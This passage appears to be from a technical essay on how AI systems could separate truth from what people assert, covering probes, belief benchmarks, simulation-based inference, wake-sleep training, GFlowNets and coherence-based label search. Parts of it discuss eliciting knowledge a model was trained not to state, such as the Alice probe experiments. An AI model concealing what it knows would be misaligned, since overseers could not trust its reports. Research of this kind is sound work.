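The results also depended on which layer was probed. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth for both names, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. Two of the seven methods found their direction without truth labels, but on average they did worse than the supervised ones. One of the two was contrast-consistent search, which looks for a quantity that behaves like a probability across a statement and its negation.

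Fine-tuning strongly encouraged these models to keep the right answer, because Alice's questions rewarded it. Ordinary text has no speaker like Alice, whose statements are always correct. The experiment shows that a network can represent a truth it was trained not to state, provided its training also required that truth somewhere, but it does not show whether a network would form such a representation from testimony alone. Later work has tried other ways to extract this knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026), for example, trains an alternate persona inside the model to report it.

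### Separating a judgement from the way it is expressed

Probes can also fail because of how a question is worded. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and trained a probe on the final layer. The probe scored 0.815 on the same scale as before. When they changed the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same probe scored 0.650.

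They repaired the probe by comparing the model's activations for the same proposed answer under different instructions, such as answering "Yes or No" or "A or B". Since the answer is the same, the differences must come from the instructions. These differences lie mostly along a few directions, typically eight. Removing those directions from the probe raised its score on the negated question to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a probe trained on that question. Finding the directions required no labels, though training the original probe did.

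The judgement also appears in earlier layers, before the wording interferes with it. Halfway through the models' layers, the unrepaired probe scored about 0.78 on ordinary questions, negated questions and questions where "No" meant correct. Nine-tenths of the way through, it scored 0.81 on ordinary questions and 0.63 on negated ones. Mallen and colleagues' probes also became less reliable in late layers.

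The method addresses only the last step in separating truth from assertion, where a model turns an internal estimate into an answer. It removes whatever changes with the instructions. A variable for what most people believe doesn't change when someone rewords the question, so the method would keep it, just as it would keep a variable for truth. The tests can't separate the two either, because they score the judgement against the answer keys of school mathematics, general knowledge and similar benchmarks.

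### Telling what someone believes from what is so

Asking a model questions is less direct than reading its activations, but it can show whether the model distinguishes belief from fact. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions built from 500 true sentences and 500 false ones. One of its 13 tasks asks, "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes, whether or not p is true.

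Fifteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were asked whether a speaker who says "I believe that p" believes p. They answered correctly 92.1 per cent of the time when p was true, but only 54.4 per cent when it was false. When the speaker said "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", GPT-4o replied that it could not be determined whether the speaker believed this. The models were correct 80.7 per cent of the time when the false belief belonged to someone else, such as "James".

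This is the reverse of truth-assertion collapse. A system that copied the text could easily answer the question, because the speaker has just stated the belief. The models seem to have answered a question about p rather than one about the speaker's belief.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten newer open models with 18 ways of stating a belief. The gap between true and false claims was 28 points for "I believe", 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and minus 14 points for "I seriously doubt". In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43 per cent of the answers explicitly checked the claim against the facts. On false claims, those answers were right 25 per cent of the time, while the other answers were right 76 per cent of the time.

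Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over four phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37 per cent. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can report a stated belief but often answer the wrong question. Their results come from one benchmark and exclude the closed commercial models.

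KaBLE also has a task that would detect copying, in which the user states a belief and the question is whether the claim is true. One of Nguyen and Salim's models, Llama 3.1 8B, answered correctly for 83 per cent of the false claims, which a system that simply repeated the user could not do. But Suzgun and colleagues made the false claims by altering details of true ones, as in the claim that QR codes were invented in the UK. Few people hold such beliefs, so a consensus system would reject them too. The result is therefore evidence against the copying solution but not against the consensus solution.

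Suzgun and colleagues also found that the models accepted true claims more often when the speaker first said "I know", with 92.1 per cent accuracy compared with 85.7 without it. This could be a sensible response to a more confident speaker or a tendency to agree with confident language. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no correct answer for a false claim that somebody says they know.

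Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", tests the link between belief and statement more closely. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether it makes sense for a speaker to say it. For models using their reasoning mode, acceptance rose by an average of 53 points when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet. Acceptance of a control sentence that always makes sense rose by only 6 points. The models therefore responded to whether the speaker was vouching for the words.

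The models were less consistent when they had to reason from belief to statement and back. Zheng and colleagues described a speaker who has evidence of rain but doesn't believe that it is raining, and asked what she could say. The models answered that she could say only that it isn't raining. When asked which speakers could have said Moore's sentence, however, they included her. Bayes' rule uses the same account of how people choose what to say in both directions, but no single account fits the models' two sets of answers. The mismatches became more frequent with reasoning switched on.

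## Training the inference network on the model's own samples or on observed text

Developers can train an inference network to consistently use a single account of how people choose their words, which Zheng and colleagues' language models failed to do. One way is to train it on the world model's own samples, as in the simulated Januaries at the frozen lake, where the computer recorded whether the lake had frozen. Real text has no such record, so the only training signal for T is how well it helps explain what people wrote.

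### Ten thousand simulated townspeople

Suppose a computer runs the correct model of the dam rumour 10,000 times. The dam has cracked in 100 runs, and the townsperson states the rumour in 90 of them. The dam is sound in the other 9,900 runs, and he states the rumour in 2,970 of those. Over the 3,060 runs with a statement, a network scores best by giving a probability of 90/3,060, or 0.029, that the dam has cracked, for an average loss of 0.13 nats. A network that copied the statement with 99 per cent confidence would have an average loss of 4.47 nats, because the recorded value of T contradicts the statement in 2,970 runs. Nobody recorded T in the lighthouse keeper's log, so the loss did not penalise copying there.

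Statisticians call this method simulation-based inference. It needs only a program that can generate data, so it works even when nobody can write down a formula for the probability of the data. For example, a simulator of testimony could first set whether the dam has cracked, who noticed and who took money to lie. It could then generate each person's statements without anyone having to calculate the probability of the whole conversation.

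But the network learns whatever assumptions are built into the simulator. The four world models below all predict that a townsperson states the rumour with probability 0.306, so we could not use records of single townspeople to tell them apart.

| World model | Prior of a crack | Probability of the statement if cracked, if sound | Runs with a statement: cracked, sound | Answer the network learns |
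|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct account | 0.01 | 0.9, 0.3 | 90, 2,970 | 0.029 |
| Talk has nothing to do with the dam | 0.01 | 0.306, 0.306 | 31, 3,029 | 0.01 |
| Most people are right | 0.2 | 0.93, 0.15 | 1,860, 1,200 | 0.61 |
| Everyone is right | 0.306 | 1, 0 | 3,060, 0 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the network can reach a loss of zero by learning the copying solution, which makes it look like the best trained of the four.

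### The inference machine

The Scientist AI, as Bengio and colleagues described it in 2025, would use this kind of signal. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and a separate neural network, the inference machine, would answer questions. Each sample from the world model would describe part of a causal theory, listing some statements, their truth values and which of them directly cause which others. In principle the inference machine could learn from these samples alone, and only the world model would have to learn from real data. How much the inference machine could train would then depend on computing power, not on the supply of data. Bengio and colleagues also allow training it on real text.

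Developers could also choose what to simulate, including dangerous situations that are rare in real data. In the earlier example, learning to recognise company assurances about dangerous products barely improved the average loss because they were so rare. If they made up half of the simulated claims, recognising them would improve the average loss by about 1.3 nats, and training would push even a small network to learn the difference.

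Developers would have to choose which cases to simulate more often by their circumstances, not by whether the dam has cracked. If they simulated as many cracked dams as sound ones, 10,000 runs would contain 4,500 true statements of the rumour and 1,500 false ones, and the network would learn to give the rumour a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.029. They can safely simulate more paid speakers, provided that the network sees who was paid and the world model still decides whether the dam has cracked. But this helps only if the world model already represents paid speakers as unreliable. Otherwise, the extra simulations give the network many examples of paid speakers telling the truth.

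A network that is too small uses a rule of thumb. Suppose half the simulated speakers are townspeople and half are engineers as reliable as the one in the earlier example. If the network does not distinguish between speakers, its best output is 0.057 for every statement, which is about twice the right answer for a townsperson and far below the 0.90 for an engineer. If most simulated speakers were reliable, failing to distinguish between them would give every claim a high probability, which is close to copying.

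The inference machine may also affect which theories the world model keeps. Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine may have to estimate how well each theory predicts the data. It would then tend to underrate theories that require a lot of computation to apply. They compare this to chemists using approximate theories because nobody can solve the equations of quantum physics for large molecules.

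The same pressure could favour a theory in which people simply report the facts. A network can apply that theory just by reading what they said, whereas a theory with bribes, rumours and private motives requires it to weigh many hidden causes. Suppose the detailed theory predicts an archive better by 20 nats, but the network's poor approximation makes it look 30 nats worse than it is, just as the evidence lower bound understates the likelihood when inference is imperfect. The theory that everyone is honest then appears to be ahead by 10 nats. If the priors are equal, it gets about 22,000 times the weight of the detailed one, so the error in inference causes an error in the world model.

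### Simulated talk and real talk

Suppose a world model assumes that the 1,000 people in a town make up their minds separately. In nearly every record it simulates, between 250 and 350 people state the rumour if the dam is sound, and between 860 and 940 do if it has cracked. In a real town, people repeat what they hear, so the number might be 640.

The network's training included no record like that, so it did not constrain the network's answer. Exact calculation would not help either. Under this world model, Bayes' rule gives a probability of a crack that is almost zero if 630 people state the rumour and almost one if 650 do. Both answers are absurd, since an ordinary observer would conclude that people were repeating one another and that the dam's condition was still in doubt.

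Developers could catch this by comparing the real count with the simulated ones and withholding an answer when they look very different. But a world model in which everyone is right would also pass this check if the rumour was heard from only one person in each town in the data, because that model predicts the statements well.

### Learning while awake and asleep

If the world model also has to learn, its training must include real data. *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) describes a method that alternates between two phases. In the sleep phase, the world model generates a hidden fact and a statement, and the inference network learns to recover the fact from the statement, as in the simulated rumour. In the wake phase, the inference network guesses the hidden fact behind a real statement, and training adjusts the world model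 to raise the joint probability of the guessed fact and the statement.

Of 10,000 real townspeople, 3,060 state the rumour. Suppose training starts with the world model in which everyone is right and a network that matches it. In the wake phase, the network infers a crack for each of the 3,060 statements and a sound dam for each of the 6,940 silences. Fitting the world model to these guesses gives a prior of 0.306 for cracks and makes everyone right, so the world model stays the same. The sleep phase then trains the network to make the same guesses again.

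The correct world model is stable too. Its inference network infers a crack for about 90 of the statements and 10 of the silences, so training the world model on those inferences gives back a prior of 0.01 and a 90 per cent chance that a person mentions a crack when there is one. The other two world models in the table are also stable. Alternating between the phases therefore will not move the learner from one of these world models to another, and the one it ends with depends on where it started.

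Bornschein and Bengio refined the method in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2014). The inference network makes several guesses about each real record, and each guess gets the weight

w = P(T, A) / q(T | A)

Importance weighting divides the probability that the world model gives to the guess and the record together by the probability that the network gave to the guess. Suppose the network gives a crack a probability of 0.5, and five of its ten guesses are cracks. Each guess of a crack gets a weight of 0.009/0.5, or 0.018, and each guess of a sound dam gets 0.297/0.5, or 0.594. The cracks then have 0.09 of a total weight of 3.06, which gives the correct posterior of 0.029.

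The weighted guesses can train the inference network as well as the world model. *Natural Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2020) distinguishes this update from the sleep update, which uses generated data. Updating with the weighted guesses trains the network on real records, such as the town where 640 people repeat the rumour. But the network still learns to match the world model's posterior, so if the world model treats those people as independent witnesses, the network will reproduce its absurd answer more accurately.

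### Drawing explanations in proportion to their weight

A full explanation of a statement is usually a story, for example that the speaker heard a groan in the night and took it for a crack. Nobody can list all such stories and add up their probabilities. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, do not need this sum. A GFlowNet learns to build objects piece by piece, producing each one with probability proportional to a score that the designer supplies. If the score of an explanation is its prior probability times the likelihood of the statement given that explanation, the trained network samples explanations from the posterior.

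For the dam there are two explanations, with scores of 0.009 for a crack and 0.297 for a sound dam. The network should therefore produce the second 33 times as often as the first. A simplified training loss for two explanations a and b with scores s is

loss = [ ln( q(a)/q(b) ) − ln( s(a)/s(b) ) ]²

The loss is about 65 when the network gives a crack a probability of 0.99, about 12 when it gives 0.5, and zero at the correct 0.029. For an explanation written as text, the loss compares the points where the text could have ended.

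*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the difference between training a model to match scores and training it to maximise them. When asked for a whole number between 0 and 100, drawn uniformly at random, a language model with 6 billion parameters strongly favoured some numbers. The researchers then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, giving every valid number the same reward. Nearly all its answers became valid, but they stayed highly skewed, because a skewed set of valid answers earns as much reward as a uniform one. GFlowNet training, which teaches the model to sample answers in proportion to their reward, reduced the divergence from the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

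This matters for testimony because a model trained on human text will also favour some explanations over others. If it most favours the explanation that people say things because those things are true, rewarding it for any adequate explanation would leave that preference in place.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to written reasoning, treating the steps between a question and its answer as the latent variable. They scored each chain of reasoning by the probability the language model assigned to the question, the chain and the answer together. With ten labelled examples, the method was 10.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary supervised training at judging whether sentences were subjective. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, it outperformed both supervised training and PPO by 63 per cent.

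The language model supplied both the prior and the likelihood. A GFlowNet trained this way samples explanations to which the language model assigns high probability, so if that model overestimates people's honesty, the samples will have the same bias.

### Explanations that the sampler never tries

Suppose a company writes that its pump does not leak. The explanation that the company is honest and the pump is sound has a posterior probability of 0.4. Six other explanations have a probability of 0.1 each. In all six the pump leaks, and in each a different person had a different reason to hide it. The total probability of a leak is therefore 0.6, but a sampler that keeps only the most probable explanation will assign probability 1 to the pump being sound.

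Whether training penalizes such an omission depends on how it measures error. The divergence in the evidence lower bound averages over the explanations that the network proposes. A network that proposes only honesty has a divergence of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, with no further penalty for omitting the other 60 per cent of the probability. As *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) explains, the sleep phase uses the opposite divergence, which averages over the posterior. About 60 per cent of the relevant simulated examples would have a leaking pump, and a network that gave them no probability would have an infinite loss.

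Training on real records doesn't have that protection. If the network in the rumour example gives a crack a probability of 0.999, all ten of its guesses will be cracks about 99 per cent of the time, leaving no sound dam for reweighting to favour. On average, the ten weighted guesses give a crack a probability of 0.990, which moves the network in the right direction but is still very far from 0.029. A GFlowNet has the same difficulty if it draws only one explanation, since its loss compares explanations with each other.

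However, a GFlowNet can learn from explanations that another process proposes, as long as that process gives every explanation some chance. Hu and colleagues mixed three sources: the network's current samples, samples from a version with adjusted randomness, and a store of earlier samples. The correct proportions give zero loss on samples from any of these sources, so the choice of source doesn't distort the answer the way simulating too many cracked dams would.

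No procedure can guarantee that it finds every good explanation. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to exploring a mountain range blind, with only an altimeter. Someone who has found one peak can guess where others might be, but cannot rule out a higher one without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories as candidates, so that it at least doesn't miss an explanation somebody has already proposed. This should help a good deal with testimony, because people have written at length about liars, fools and gossips, but it would help less with a new kind of deception.

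### A truth label for every step of an argument

The closest existing experiment to training T on observed text is in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025). Language models often write reasoning that contains false steps. Kim and colleagues kept the text of each step unchanged and added a hidden yes/no variable for whether the step is correct. The step's text corresponds to A, and the hidden variable corresponds to T.

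The signal for the labels comes from the final answer. Suppose a chain of reasoning states that every impus is cold and that Rex is an impus, but the correct answer is that Rex is not cold. That answer is improbable if both steps are true and more probable if one is false. Kim and colleagues scored each set of labels by

P(labels | question, steps) × P(correct answer | question, steps, labels)

using a language model for both factors. With 13 steps there are 8,192 possible sets, so they searched. At each round they flipped one label at random and kept the change if it raised the score. If it lowered the score, they kept it only sometimes, and less and less often as the search went on.

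After 200 rounds, 91 to 96 per cent of the search's labels were right on logic problems about invented creatures, depending on the model. When the same models were shown the right answer and asked directly which steps were correct, they got at most 69 per cent right. The search got 84 to 94 per cent right on commonsense questions but only 61 to 75 per cent on school mathematics, where it still beat each model's best direct method by 5 to 9 points. In mathematics, flagging an error isn't enough, because the calculation has to be redone before the later steps can be checked.

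Kim and colleagues then used the search results for 5,000 logic problems to train an inference network that labels the steps without seeing the answer. On new problems, including ones with longer chains than it had trained on, about 95 per cent of its labels were right for the larger of two models. This is good evidence that a network can learn to judge whether statements are true when nobody has labelled them, if something else in the data depends on the judgement.

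The search relied on an answer known to be correct. If the answer key contained a popular misconception, the search would favour labels that lead to it. Most of the errors were artificial, introduced at random into sound reasoning, though preliminary tests on the models' own mistakes were encouraging. Krestnikov's experiments suggested that random errors are easier to detect than a consistent false story. The search also looks for the single best set of labels and does not estimate probabilities. For the dam rumour, it would answer "false", the likelier value, and discard the 0.029 probability that the rumour is true.

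### What more computation can repair

Extra computation can remove much of the error in applying a world model that someone else supplies. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether language models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In one test, each trial uses a new world of proteins with made-up names and random probabilities, so that a model can't rely on memory. The researchers fix the prior and, after each simulated measurement, compare the model's stated probabilities with the exact or numerically approximated posterior. Their divergence measure heavily penalises a model for discarding a hypothesis that the posterior still allows.

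Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posteriors exactly in the simpler worlds, and when they could run code, they came close even where no exact formula exists. But the researchers set how the measurements depended on the proteins, so the models did not have to work out whether their instruments were reliable.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors in approximating the Bayesian posterior from errors in the posterior itself. Their predictor is meant to approximate the posterior for a fixed prior and fixed data, and they assume that more computation brings it closer. The posterior can still be wrong if there is too little data, the prior is poor, or no candidate theory is correct. They require at least one correct candidate, which they consider plausible because their theories can use any natural language, mathematics or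 computer code.

They also define overconfidence relative to the posterior. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, a predictor fails if it gives a claim a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. They prove that if the predictor converges to the posterior, the share of questions on which it fails this way shrinks to zero. The proof does not rule out overconfident predictions when the posterior is itself overconfident.

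The dam rumour shows how that could happen. The rows of the earlier table fit equally well, so a learner that keeps one best-fitting theory may keep the one in which everyone is right and answer 1. The Scientist AI would average over theories instead. With equal weights on the four rows, the average answer is 0.41, which is wrong but reflects uncertainty. However, the theory that everyone is right has only one number to specify, compared with three for the correct theory. If the simpler theory is therefore ten bits shorter than each of the others, it gets about a thousand times the weight of each, and the average rises to 0.998. More computation would bring the inference network's answer closer to 0.998, not to 0.029.

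## Logical consistency as pressure towards a separate truth variable

In the last calculation, the theory that everyone is right was the most probable because it was short and no townsperson had contradicted another. Suppose one townsperson now says that the dam has cracked and another says that it has not. They cannot both be right, so the theory gives this record probability zero, and Bayes' rule eliminates it however short it is. If the other three theories predict the disagreement equally well, the average answer for a single statement about the next dam falls from 0.998 to about 0.22.

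The contradiction does not rule out a looser theory, in which each speaker is right 99 per cent of the time. Under that theory, about 2 per cent of pairs of speakers would contradict each other. In the correct account of the rumour, 18 per cent of pairs do, whether the dam is sound or cracked. If we look only at whether each pair contradicts, about 28 pairs are enough to cancel a ten-bit advantage for the looser theory. Every contradiction contains at least one falsehood, so we can use contradictions to set a minimum on how often people are wrong, even if nobody inspects a dam.

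This works only if the model links the two claims. Otherwise, a copying solution could keep unrelated truth variables for "the dam has cracked" and "the dam has not cracked" and set both to 1, which coherence constraints rule out.

### The rules and a penalty for breaking them

Let q(x) be the probability that the network gives to claim x. Probability theory requires, for any claims x and y:

- Negation: q(x) + q(not x) = 1
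- Conjunction: q(x and y) ≤ q(x), q(x and y) ≤ q(y), and q(x and y) ≥ q(x) + q(y) − 1
- Entailment: q(x) ≤ q(y) whenever x entails y

For example, "the dam cracked on Tuesday" entails "the dam has cracked", so it can't be more probable. A designer can turn each rule into a penalty by squaring the amount by which the network breaks it. For negation and entailment, the penalty is

[q(x) + q(not x) − 1]² + max(0, q(x) − q(y))²

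and each conjunction rule adds a term like the second one. Training then minimises the sum over many groups of related claims, along with the ordinary loss.

A copying network that gives 0.99 to both the rumour and its denial has a negation penalty of 0.98², or about 0.96. The right answers after the contradiction, 0.01 and 0.99, have a penalty of zero, but so do 0.5 and 0.5, and so does the unused latent, which gives 0.01 and 0.99 whatever anyone says. The penalty therefore stops the network from giving high probability to both claims, but it doesn't teach the network how to weigh the two speakers.

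Conjunction can rule out a reversal of true and false that negation cannot. Suppose the network gives every claim the probability that its opposite deserves, as the three logbooks allowed. The negation rule still holds. But if x and y are independent and each has probability 0.5, the right answer for "x and y" is 0.25, and the reversed network gives 0.75, which is more than it gives to either claim alone. A network can still satisfy all the rules by reversing only the simple claims and working out the compound ones from them. "Fog on Monday and Tuesday" would then stand for clear weather on both days.

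### Why every consistent story passes

Call any assignment of true or false to all the claims a story if it obeys logic. The proof that the rules cannot single out the true story takes two lines:

1. Set q(x) = 1 if x is true in the story and q(x) = 0 if it is not. The story obeys logic, so every rule holds and the penalty is zero.
2. Every rule is a linear equation or inequality, so the rules also hold for any weighted average of stories.

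The second line covers common opinion. Suppose that 60 per cent of a town believes the dam has cracked, the rest believes it has not, and each person's views are consistent. The share of people who believe each claim is then an average over consistent sets of beliefs, so a network that outputs these shares satisfies every consistency rule exactly.

A network that outputs 1 for whatever most people believe can break the consistency rules. Suppose a third of the town believes that the dam has cracked and the reservoir is full, a third believes only that the dam has cracked, and a third believes only that the reservoir is full. Two-thirds believe each claim, but only a third believe both, so the network outputs 1 for each claim and 0 for their conjunction, which breaks the conjunction rule. The penalty would push it towards a more consistent version of common opinion, such as the share of people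 who believe each statement, without bringing it closer to the truth about the dam.

Many eighteenth-century chemists, following Georg Stahl, held that things burn by releasing a substance called phlogiston. In their account, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can hold no more phlogiston, and charcoal leaves little ash because it is nearly all phlogiston. Heating a metal drives phlogiston off and leaves a powder, and heating the powder with charcoal puts the phlogiston back and restores the metal. These claims support one another, and much of the account stays intact if one replaces "releases phlogiston" with "takes up oxygen", so checking it for contradictions would have done little to show that it was false.

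The powder weighed more than the metal, but some defenders made the account consistent again by saying that phlogiston had negative weight. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier heated metals in sealed vessels and found that the total weight stayed the same until he opened them and air rushed in to replace what the metal had taken from the air inside.

### Looking for truth with the negation rule

The rules can also help to find a truth variable in a language model that already exists. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no true labels. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the method subtracts the average activations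 of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the negation rule. The second is there because a probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy the first. For the dam rumour and its denial, the loss is as follows:

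| Probe's answers | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes both speakers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Correct posterior after one statement | 0.029 | 0.971 | 0.0008 |
| Certain that the dam has cracked | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss rules out copying, but it also favours a confident wrong answer over justified uncertainty. It is therefore better suited to questions with clear answers than to estimating posteriors, and Burns and colleagues list calibration among the improvements still needed.

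Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on true labels. In another test, each question followed a series of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. However, a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so it is unclear whether the falsehoods caused the drop.

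The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better score, but they also describe how conjunction could identify the true group. If two statements fall in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group containing the joined statement is then the false one, provided the model processes "and" correctly.

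They also tried a method that ignores the negation rule. It takes the difference between the two activations for each question and classifies questions along the direction in which these differences vary most. It was right 70.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as the probe. This suggests that much of the probe's success came from comparing "Yes" with "No" and little from the rule.

### A probe that follows Alice

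Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, can reach the lowest possible loss. Let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then zero, and so is the second, since one of the two probabilities is 0. The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to represent them, and training may not find them.

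Their experiments tested which solution training finds in practice. The researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. In one version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods predicted Alice's opinion well but failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. The probe had come close to the copying solution, with Alice as the source it copied.

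The researchers point out that the probe might instead detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the proposed answer, not what Alice believes. A further experiment makes this less likely. Its prompt never gave Alice's view on the text in question. It showed only that she classifies texts correctly except when they are about companies, which she always gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's wrong answers on companies and did well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answers.

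*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to an assumption behind the original method. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the method assumes that the next most prominent is the one between true and false, which it may not be.

Farquhar and colleagues expect more consistency rules to remove crude distractions, but not the beliefs of people whom a model can simulate, since those beliefs can satisfy the same rules. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could check each one and pick out the model's own knowledge. Neither side has counted these features, but Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

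### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization adds a stronger requirement than logic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take a set of unlabelled claims and search for the labels that maximise

score = α × Σ ln P(labelᵢ | claimᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

where P comes from a language model that has had only next-word training, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others.

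They illustrate it with two pairs of opposing claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. Logic requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four labellings. The labelling that favours honesty and correct code scores highest. The one that favours lying and cheating is just as consistent, but it scores lower because it fits badly with what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

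There are too many labellings to try them all, so the method searches in much the same way as Kim and colleagues searched for false steps in reasoning. It starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing any contradictions as it goes. The labels then serve as training data. The accuracy of the resulting models, in per cent, was:

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Training on human or benchmark labels | Contrast-consistent search |
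|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

The first row is the most relevant to the consensus solution, because a model that followed popular opinion would do badly on TruthfulQA. The result shows that the model had a concept closer to the truth than popular opinion. But corrections of well-known misconceptions also appear in print, so the concept could be "what a careful reference book would say". Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the benchmark was in the model's training text.

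The contradiction rule mattered less than the predictability of the labels. Removing the rule lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. When the task was to choose the better reply, however, the search without the rule nearly always gave every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others. The rule therefore excluded this trivial solution, and the labels otherwise depended on concepts the model already had.

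Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, so the method seldom swaps true and false. But when the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the search did no better than guessing, because the model had no basis for connecting "better" with the sun.

Wen and colleagues also compared the labels from their search with random labels of the same accuracy. Models did better with the labels from the search, and the researchers suspect this may be because those labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors come from a consistent concept that differs slightly from the intended one, and a coherence score would not detect them.

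*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers and treats the language model as a prior, so the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description under that prior. The paper argues that a model trained on the largest available sample is the best available prior. Whether these methods recover a truth variable then depends on which sets of answers the model gives high joint probability. Krestnikov's small models gave a single false rule about as much probability as correct mathematics, so a search guided by one of them would give correct solutions little advantage.

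### How coherent models' probabilities are

Filbry and colleagues used an old betting argument to test whether the probabilities that language models state obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, and will buy a ticket on each at that price. Each ticket pays 1 if its outcome happens. The tickets cost 1.1 together and only one can pay, so the buyer is sure to lose 0.1. Probabilities allow a sure loss of this kind only if they break a rule of probability.

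The questions were about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95 per cent on a review site. Ten scenarios tested whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes summed to one, ten tested entailment, and ten tested whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. The models were Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, released between 2024 and 2026.

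When each question had its own chat, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. When related questions shared one chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. These rates are rough, since they come from three models and ten scenarios per rule. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of beliefs to draw on across chats. An inference network that answers each query in a single pass also handles each query separately, so a coherence penalty would have to act across queries during training.

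They also used a guessing game, in which a model asks yes/no questions to identify an animal. They compared the probability it gave each animal with the probability that Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is for each animal. Without written reasoning, the two diverged after a few questions, but with it, Gemma's probabilities stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

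Models handle negation poorly even when they answer only yes or no. Jang and colleagues repaired a probe that failed on negated questions, and also scored the models' own answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the question was negated, or when "No", "False" or "0" meant correct, the answers' scores fell by 0.127 on average, while the repaired probe's fell by only 0.024. A model's answers may therefore contradict each other even when its internal estimates do not.

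### What the rules contribute to meaning

The Scientist AI's training target is a Bayesian posterior, which obeys every rule of probability by definition. Bengio and colleagues also expect a truth variable to get its meaning from its relations to paraphrases, translations, entailments, contradictions, deductions and measurements, and to the sources that assert or deny it, rather than from the words in its name. The variable "the dam has cracked" should be as probable as its French translation, incompatible with "the dam is intact", and at least as probable as "the dam cracked on Tuesday".

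These relations exclude some wrong meanings more easily than others:

| What "x is true" might stand for | Contradiction | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has said x | Fails, because people disagree | Fails, because different people may say x and y |
| Most people believe x | Passes if everyone has a view | Can fail, as with the dam and the reservoir |
| A consistent popular theory implies x | Passes | Passes |

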